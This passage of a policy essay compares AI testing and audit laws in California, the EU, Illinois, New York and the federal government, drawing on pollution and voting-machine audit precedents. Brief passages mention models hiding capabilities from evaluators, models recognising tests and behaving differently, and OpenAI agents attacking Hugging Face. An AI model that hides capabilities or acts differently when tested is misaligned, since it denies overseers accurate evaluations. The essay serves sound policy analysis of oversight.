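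The choice of comparison can determine whether a model needs more safeguards. Suppose novices score 20% on such a task with the tools of 2021, 40% with the AI models already on sale, and 60% with a new model. The new model triples the 2021 score but raises the score with existing models by only half. A company whose threshold was a doubling would have to add safeguards under the first comparison but not the second.

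The second comparison would also let risk grow in small steps. If each new model raised novices' scores by half over the previous model, none would reach the threshold, but after three releases novices would score more than three times as high as at the start.

SB 53 suggests which comparison to use. It excludes information that people can already get from sources other than AI models, which implies that information available only from a competitor's chatbot still counts. But it doesn't specify how to build this comparison into a test. It also doesn't define "expert-level", so a company could reasonably test a model's answers against those of a doctoral student or a veteran weapons scientist.

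Both companies wrote these versions before SB 53 took effect, and little in the Act would have required them to agree. The differences mean that nobody can rank the two companies' models by comparing which thresholds each has crossed, but they don't show that either company was careless.

### The European duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act starts with a duty to test models rather than to publish a plan. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. When the Act passed, no standardised protocol existed for most of the relevant dangers.

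Until harmonised standards are ready, developers who sign a voluntary code of practice can rely on it to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code. They published three drafts and a final version between November 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups.

The drafts changed considerably on which dangers a provider must test for. Large-scale discrimination shows this well:

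1. The first draft listed it among six systemic risks, with cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation, and the use of AI to automate AI research.
2. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that providers could consider.
3. The final code requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide what else to assess. Only four risks are compulsory for everyone: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

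Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final wording partly meets their objection. That April, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported that the drafters had held separate workshops for model providers, while other participants had far less opportunity to make their case.

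Privileged access doesn't show that a company asked for this change, and there is a reasonable argument for making it. Discrimination usually depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and the Act's high-risk rules cover those uses separately. That argument became weaker when the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027.

For the four compulsory risks, the code is more demanding than SB 53. Providers must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art and must try to prevent a model from hiding what it can do. The code suggests usually giving evaluators at least 20 business days. Providers must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, whereas California receives summaries. But providers still define their own risk tiers and decide, with reasons, what level of risk is acceptable. California also leaves that decision to developers.

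OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It also promised to treat signatories still implementing the code as acting in good faith. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order a provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

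### Federal testing behind closed doors

No US federal statute requires developers to test their models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 by agreement with the companies, and other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank.

On June 2, 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. Developers would let the government measure their models' abilities and give it confidential access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal affairs site, pointed out that a binding system would have needed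 authority from Congress.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The public therefore doesn't know which tests the government runs, what results would worry officials, or what happens to a model that does badly.

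The argument that the system works as licensing is based on what happened to two companies that June. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for wider use, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to both, and Anthropic withdrew the models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the department's action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

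Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that a company that had seen Anthropic's models disappear could not treat such a request as optional.

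This is a persuasive account of the pressure on developers, since in both cases the public could use a model only after the government stopped objecting. But under a normal licensing system, applicants know what they have to show and can appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. A developer trying to pass the government's test would not have known what it had to show.

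The government could publish the dangers it tests for, its pass marks and the consequences of failing, while keeping the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. The White House Accord, signed in September, added voluntary commitments on safety teams and outside auditors but did not make the testing framework public.

### Which promises a company can be fined for breaking

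The best argument for letting developers define their own tests is that they know more than regulators and can change a test quickly. If a legislature had written a method for measuring cyber risk into law in 2025, it would probably have designed the method for models that answer questions, not for hundreds of agents acting together.

SB 53 also made voluntary promises enforceable. Without it, the Midas Project could have embarrassed OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company would have faced no fine for departing from its framework. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a breach to the Attorney General, which matters because they can see test results that outsiders can't.

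A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one company commits in its framework not to release a model that completes more than 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and a second commits only to take the results of cyber evaluations into account. Each tests a model, finds a success rate of 35% and releases it. The first company has broken its framework and can be fined up to $1 million. The second has probably complied, as long as someone looked at the results before the release. Lawyers would then have good reason to advise the first company to remove its number next year, and no reason to advise the second to add one.

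Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires a company, at minimum, to adopt a voluntary plan "of your choice" and be honest about it. Publicity may keep companies above that minimum. A company must publish and justify any material change to its plan, and customers, journalists or rival developers may notice when a threshold disappears. Companies that sign the EU's code also commit to more than California requires. But these pressures are weakest for a company that never wrote down a threshold, because it has none to remove.

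In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The request could be motivated by safety, competition or both, so legislators would do better to judge each proposed change by its effect. Requiring developers to state a numerical threshold would cost a competitor little, but requiring a particular expensive evaluation might favour the company that had already built it.

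Even a precise threshold works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a good score on any required test may partly reflect the model recognising that it was being tested.

New York could improve on California without choosing the tests itself. Its new office could use its power over reporting to require each developer to state in a filing, before testing a model, which evaluation it will run, what comparison it will use and what result would stop a release. Developers would still make those choices, but the office could compare them across companies, and a company could no longer wait until it had seen the score to say what its threshold meant.

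## Choosing the tester and keeping it independent

Stating a threshold before a test does little good if the person who runs the test wants the model to pass. A legislature can leave the testing to the developer, let the developer hire an auditor, have a public body assign an auditor and pay it from a common fund, or give the job to a state laboratory. The developer knows the system best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An auditor hired by the developer may be more detached but depends on the developer for next year's contract. An assigned auditor is free of that pressure but may need months to learn how the system works. A state laboratory needs public money and has to recruit staff who could often earn more at the companies they test.

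Most AI testing laws so far rely on the developer or on an auditor that the regulated company chooses and pays. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly emissions audit to the state's pollution regulator. The court that created the system included serious safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports.

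Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the audits there in four ways:

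1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced repeat measurements of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

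The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of those plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the repeat measurements exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%.

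Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. Better auditors joining the experiment therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement.

The plants with the new audits also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator focused on extreme violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was under one and a half times the limit.

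The finding on pollution is less certain than the one on false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, so the bonus probably helped. The researchers doubt that the other changes would have much effect alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. The researchers put the package's cost at about $1,300 per plant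 and, much more tentatively, its benefit at $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer hires its own auditor, because the developer, like a factory, can pick a lenient one and replace a strict one. The Gujarat results also suggest that lawmakers shouldn't expect much from auditor qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence if the client still hires the auditor.

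Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI testing. Two competent people who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, so a large and consistent gap suggests that one is lying. But competent evaluators testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks can honestly get very different scores if one gives the model better tools or more attempts. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second evaluator, both would have a reason to use the most conventional test, even if it was a poor one. A second evaluator could still catch an auditor that reported tests it never ran, if the auditor had to keep its prompts, settings and outputs.

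Random checks are also less likely to reach an auditor who files few reports. Suppose a team in Gujarat filed false reports on 15 plants, and each report had a 20% chance of a repeat check. The chance of at least one check would be 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. An AI auditor with a single large client would face only a 20% chance each year. Since only a few companies are large enough to fall under laws like Illinois's SB 315, a regulator could check every audit, and probably should.

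Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be more awkward than assigning auditors to plants was in Gujarat, where an auditor spent about a day at a plant in each of three seasons. An evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems and will see valuable secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing.

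A regulator also has to act on what auditors find. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat had good reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could shut them down. An AI developer has less reason to worry about an audit that leads only to a published summary.

### Voting machines and the laboratories their makers paid

American voting machines are a closer precedent for software. The federal government issued standards in 1990 and revised them in 2002. They were voluntary, but many states would only buy machines that met them. From 1994, an association of state election directors approved a few private laboratories to do the testing. The manufacturer chose a laboratory, paid it and usually kept the report confidential.

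Parts of the 2002 standards were very specific. During testing, a machine could make at most one error in 500,000 ballot positions, and no more than half of its software modules could be longer than 60 lines. It also had to average at least 163 hours between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, about 9% of machines that just met that requirement would still fail during a 15-hour election day. On security, the standards largely left the laboratories to design their own tests, so laboratories that depended on manufacturers for business decided what the most important undefined requirement meant in practice.

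Ciber, a Colorado company, had tested the software of most of the country's electronic voting systems. In 2002 Congress created the Election Assistance Commission and made it responsible for accrediting laboratories. When the commission's inspectors visited Ciber in 2006, they found that the company wasn't following its own quality-control procedures and couldn't document that it had run all the required tests. The commission denied Ciber interim accreditation but didn't announce the decision. Voters learned of it from the New York Times in January 2007, two months after an election that relied on machines Ciber had approved.

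Because records were missing, nobody could check whether Ciber had skipped tests. New York State, a public client, had itself chosen Ciber to test machines it was considering, and it suspended the work after the news came out.

Later in 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, asked researchers led by the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. All three systems had passed the federal tests and had state approval. The researchers had the machines, manuals and source code, and defeated the security of all three systems within about two months. They found that an attacker with access to a single Diebold machine could plant a virus that spread through the election office's central computer to other machines.

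Manufacturers and local election officials objected that a real attacker would not have the source code or weeks in a laboratory, and that the researchers had ignored seals, guards and poll workers. This is a fair objection to treating the results as a prediction that elections would be stolen, but it does less to excuse the laboratories, which also had the source code and whose job included reviewing it. Bowen withdrew approval of all three systems, then allowed them back under stricter conditions, which limited most polling places to one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine, mainly for voters with disabilities.

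The federal system also changed in 2007, when the Election Assistance Commission began certifying voting machines itself, using laboratories that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had assessed. The commission publishes test plans and reports. In 2008 it suspended another laboratory, SysTest, for poor test methods and unqualified staff, then reinstated it the following year. Manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratory.

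This reform is much weaker than Gujarat's, but the suspension suggests that inspecting testers can help even when their clients pay them. Inspectors need something definite to compare the work with, though, so a laboratory that must run a set list of tests is easier to check than an auditor that writes its own list.

### Illinois requires an audit but names no method

The yearly audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The law is fairly detailed about the auditor:

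- It must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models, as Levi and colleagues note.
- It can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.
- It must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can impose security and confidentiality protocols, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

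Illinois's law requires the audit report to state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also name the people who took part in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which examined the law as a possible model, lists these requirements. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency.

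The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name an audit method. An auditor can therefore choose its own. The report must describe the method, and readers can learn what it was only from there.

In the earlier example, a developer's frontier AI framework rules out releasing a model that succeeds in more than 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The developer's records show a score of 18%. One auditor interviews the managers responsible, confirms that the test report predates the release and concludes that the company substantially complied. Another reruns the attacks with better tools, and the model succeeds in 31%. The law would accept either approach. The second auditor might even reach the same conclusion, because the developer ran the test it had promised and got a score under its limit.

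The second auditor would also need access to the model. The law's phrase "materials reasonably necessary" might cover such access, but an auditor that plans only to review documents won't ask for it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as an evaluation of compliance, internal controls and governance, which an accounting firm could do largely from records.

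"Substantially" is also open to interpretation. If a developer ran nine of the ten evaluations in its framework but skipped the one on biological weapons, one auditor could call that 90% compliance and another a failure. Either way, the report would have to mention the omission if the auditor considered it material.

The rule on fees addresses only part of the problem found in Gujarat. A plant there could pay for a favourable report, but it could also hire a different auditor the next year. SB 315 bars paying for a favourable report but doesn't bar switching auditors, so an auditor can be paid in full for a critical report and still lose the client.

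Federal rules might eventually replace Illinois's audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's emergency management agency must list any federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose requirements, including those on audits, are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers could then satisfy the state law by complying with those federal requirements. One candidate is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026. The draft would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. A federal centre would license and discipline the auditors and refer their findings to the Attorney General. The centre would supervise auditors much more closely than Illinois does, but developers would still choose them.

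### California lets auditors propose their own methods

California addressed who may call themselves an AI auditor before requiring anyone to hire one. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

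The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements and the criteria for choosing IVOs. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, but it doesn't have to choose a benchmark or a pass mark itself. Two state-designated IVOs could therefore test the same model for the same risk in different ways and reach opposite conclusions.

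The argument for this approach, as for letting developers define their own tests, is that specialists know more than officials and can adapt faster. Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods, so officials could compare them and eventually adopt the best. But an IVO doesn't have to file its first summary until at least a year after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, officials will have little to compare before 2029.

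SB 813 allows the company under assessment to pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In Gujarat, however, the market rate was well below the cost of the work, because plants were buying favourable reports and the cheapest way to produce one was to skip the measurements. Requiring the fee to cover the cost of the tests would offer better protection.

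The agency can suspend or terminate an IVO's designation for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records, weak cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on its integrity or competence. It would have to learn of the problem before it could use most of these powers, but the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of an IVO's tests.

No developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as a "voluntary flexible framework". The main legal incentive applies in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, where an audit of the system under a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A chatbot company accused of injuring a user could show the jury a favourable audit, but the user's lawyer could argue that the auditor had tested for the wrong thing. An unfavourable audit would be relevant too, so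 a cautious company might prefer not to commission an audit.

The provision refers to audits done under a standard "identified under this chapter", but the enacted law no longer has a state body that adopts standards. Working groups are supposed to help identify standards, and applicants propose their own methods. A court may have to decide whether an IVO's own approved method counts as such a standard.

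### How SB 813 lost its standards commission

Legislators replaced the original text of SB 813, a 2025 California bill on an unrelated subject, with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models as safe. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification would at first have given a developer a defence in personal injury lawsuits. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. By January 2026 the bill had dropped the presumption and added a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission.

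| | January 2026 | July 2026 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of standards | IVOs write their own, and a commission reviews and compares them | A seven-member commission writes them | Applicants propose methods, and a state agency sets criteria for IVOs |
| Job of an IVO | Certify models and withdraw certificates | Judge whether a system substantially exceeds the legal minimum | Assess risks and identify how to measure them |
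| Audit's effect in court | No provision | Relevant, not conclusive | Relevant, not conclusive |

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, proposed the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom's argument comparing IVOs to the private bodies that write American accounting standards. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed the January version, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation and lawyers who represent injured consumers.

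Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, asked for the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members, and the bill's author agreed to let the legislature appoint two. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for everything from health care to transport. It also complained that the bill didn't say whether the commission would have to follow the normal state rulemaking process, including public comment and court review. The committee's staff took these complaints seriously and suggested adding staff to the commission or having working groups draft the standards.

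Legislators instead removed the commission and its standards after the July hearing. The version history doesn't record who asked for the change. They then made two more edits before the final vote. A summer draft would have barred an IVO from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed, but the final text dropped the word "financial" and allowed the company to pay the IVO. The second edit changed the definition of an audit from a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and the like to a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law.

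The case for regulatory capture is incomplete. Removing the commission did give its opponents much of what they wanted, and the result suits auditors that would like to sell their own methods. The Senate had passed the January version 31–7, and it approved the final one 37–0. But Fathom and Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, had both supported the July version with its state standards, so they may not have wanted those standards removed. The Chamber's point about expertise was reasonable, and a new commission would have cost money. Keeping the ban on financial dependence might have left IVOs with no way to get paid, because the bill provided no other source of funds.

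California has often stopped short of requiring audits. The Assembly committee listed four earlier AI bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements in the legislature. It also quoted industry groups, which called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards for auditors' work or conduct. The registry and the IVO criteria could address that complaint, which would leave opponents of a later audit requirement with one fewer argument.

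### Auditors by the end of the year: the White House Accord

Federal officials have tried to get auditors into companies much sooner through the voluntary White House Accord. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

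The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards exist, whereas Ciber's clients at least had a published standard to cite. The early start may do little harm, since an auditor needs time to learn about a client, but it lets the companies choose auditors, agree on the scope of the work and get used to a method before anyone has told them what the controls should achieve.

The companies also hire the auditors, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks embarrassment more than a fine. But the Accord should produce some experience of auditing these companies a year before Illinois requires it. Illinois's auditors have to follow "best practices" and may well adopt whatever emerges from the Accord, which makes the January standards more important than their voluntary status suggests.

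### A state laboratory in New York

New York will instead test models itself. On November 10, 2026, Governor Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will test the most advanced systems, do research and train safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). It will be based at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, and use computers from the state's Empire AI programme (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reported that more than 80 scientists will take part.

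The researchers will examine whether systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the aim as checking companies' work instead of taking their word for it.

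This resembles California's 2007 review of voting machines, in which Secretary of State Debra Bowen asked university researchers to re-examine machines that were already certified. Bowen could get the source code and could stop counties from using a machine that did badly. The New York centre may lack both powers. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, doesn't let the state block the release of a model. The centre can test any model on sale, as any customer can, but for unreleased models and internal records it will need either the developers' cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

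Acting on the results will also take staff. The state office that will oversee AI developers made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Eighty scientists could easily produce more findings than it can follow up on.

Public testers also face pressure. The centre depends on the state for money, and a governor who wants AI companies to invest in the state may not welcome a harsh report about one of them. Such pressure would be harder to hide if the centre published its methods and results on a fixed schedule.

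### Getting closer to the Gujarat conditions

None of the American arrangements combines an assigned auditor, payment from a common fund and repeat checks.

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund, at a flat rate | 20% of readings |
| Voting machines before 2007 | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | None required |
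| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | None required |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | None required |
| White House Accord | Company | Company | Not known |
| New York's centre | State | State | Could repeat developers' own tests |

A state could create a closer match by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, assigning one to each large developer for three years and paying the evaluators from a levy on all the developers. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed federal rules that included part of this idea. The proposal suggested government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. It would also give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and let them publish their disagreements with the developer's risk assessments, which is more than SB 315 clearly guarantees.

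Developers would have some fair objections to assignment. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models well, and some of those already work for a developer or receive money from one. A company assigned a poor evaluator for three years would get bad advice and couldn't replace the evaluator. Each additional group with access to unreleased models also increases the risk that secrets leak. A state could meet some of these concerns by letting a developer reject one assigned evaluator without giving a reason, as lawyers can with jurors, and by requiring evaluators to work on the developer's computers.

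Repeat checks would be easier to add than assignment, because developers could keep choosing their auditors. Illinois could require auditors to keep their prompts, settings and outputs, and have a second evaluator rerun part of the work each year. SB 315 doesn't provide for this, but its auditors must describe their methods, so outsiders may be able to attempt a rerun anyway. Once the first audit reports appear in 2028, New York's centre could run the same tests on the released models and publish any differences, if the developers' redactions leave enough detail to repeat the tests.

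## Checking what a testing law produced: the New York City audits in practice

The first audit reports under Illinois's SB 315 are more than a year away, but employers in New York City have had to publish audits of their hiring software since July 2023. Researchers have probably studied these audits more closely than the results of any other AI testing law.

The law was supposed to work through publicity. Employers would publish their software's impact ratios, applicants could avoid employers whose tools looked biased, and employers and vendors would have a reason to switch to fairer tools. Two groups of researchers and the New York State Comptroller have investigated three of the four things needed to judge whether this happened: which employers the law covers, whether their audits measured bias correctly, and whether the city caught those that broke the law. Nobody has measured the fourth,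 whether hiring became fairer.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits the way a job applicant might. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit and for the notice telling applicants that software will assess them. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

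Students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Students often ran out of time after clicking through nearly 20 pages. Some employers put the documents in website footers or FAQs, and others mixed them in with privacy and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents students flagged as possible audits were audits.

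The true number was probably a little higher, since two employers replied with audits the students hadn't found. The sample also leans toward professional jobs, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

The 5% rate may not reflect widespread disobedience. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to mean that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it. An employer with no audit on its website may be obeying the law because it doesn't use such software, or gives the software too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, is still looking for an auditor, or has decided to withhold a bad result.

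The compliance rate therefore can't be determined without knowing how many of the 267 employers used covered software. It was 100% if only the 14 that posted audits used it, but about 10% if half of the 267 did.

The law's narrow definition of a covered tool makes this worse. Two companies can use the same software, but only the one that relies mainly on the software's score needs an audit, and outsiders don't know how much weight each company gives the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City. That choice may count as an effect of the law, but it leaves no audit to find.

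A published audit doesn't prove that the law covers the audited tool. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was exempt.

### Audits that employers kept to themselves

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This record is suspiciously good, because auditors told Groves and colleagues, in a companion study, that many or even most hiring tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before their search began and didn't respond when they contacted it.

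An employer could rationally withhold a bad result. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination suit worth much more. The evidence of withholding is a good reason not to treat the published ratios as typical of the software New York employers use. But it comes from anonymous interviews and one deleted report, so it doesn't show that employers hid bad results on a large scale, and the tools with published results might be better than average.

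Connecticut has dealt with this incentive differently. Its law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when deciding discrimination claims. Employers therefore have some reason to test their software, but no duty to test it or to show applicants the results.

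### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and by early November 2024 had 44 reports from the websites of 31 organisations, including software vendors. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, so the researchers divided them into 116 audits. They lost another report because its publisher took it down before they had saved a proper copy, and they noticed other publishers replacing the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

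Their results look much worse than those of the Cornell search, since 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference could come from counting audits rather than individual ratios. An audit can contain up to 23 ratios, one for each of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and their fourteen combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the Cornell data, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 38% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

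Gerchick and colleagues also counted the results for sex, race, and combinations of the two as separate sets. Of these sets, 23% included a ratio below 0.8, and none of those compared applicants by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the software selected or scored a non-White group at less than 0.8 times the rate for White applicants. The other sets with a low ratio showed no clear pattern.

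A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is biased. Some of the combined groups are very small, and the auditor compares each with whichever group did best, so chance alone will produce some low ratios.

54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. This is impossible under DCWP's definition, which requires the auditor to divide by the highest rate. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which combined its data in a way that sometimes made a group without the highest rate the basis for comparison. In another report, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

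The choice of comparison group can decide whether a tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 50% of White applicants, 45% of Black applicants and 60% of a very small group. If the auditor divides by 60%, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75, which is below four-fifths. If the auditor ignores the small group and divides by 50%, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, which is above it, and the small group's ratio is 1.2. Ignoring the small group is defensible, because its high rate may be a fluke and the city's rule lets auditors omit its ratio, but two competent auditors could publish different results from the same data.

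The formula can also make the better-treated group look disadvantaged. HackerRank, which makes software for testing programmers, published an audit of a tool that detects plagiarism, and applicants don't want to be flagged by it. If the tool flags 2% of one group and 10% of another, the group it flags less often gets a ratio of 0.2. The researchers left such tools out of their analysis of the ratios.

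### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Employers must publish the number of applicants whom the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits had left out applicants for this reason, and several had left out far more applicants than they included.

They worked out how much the missing applicants could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* more applicants are of unknown race. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

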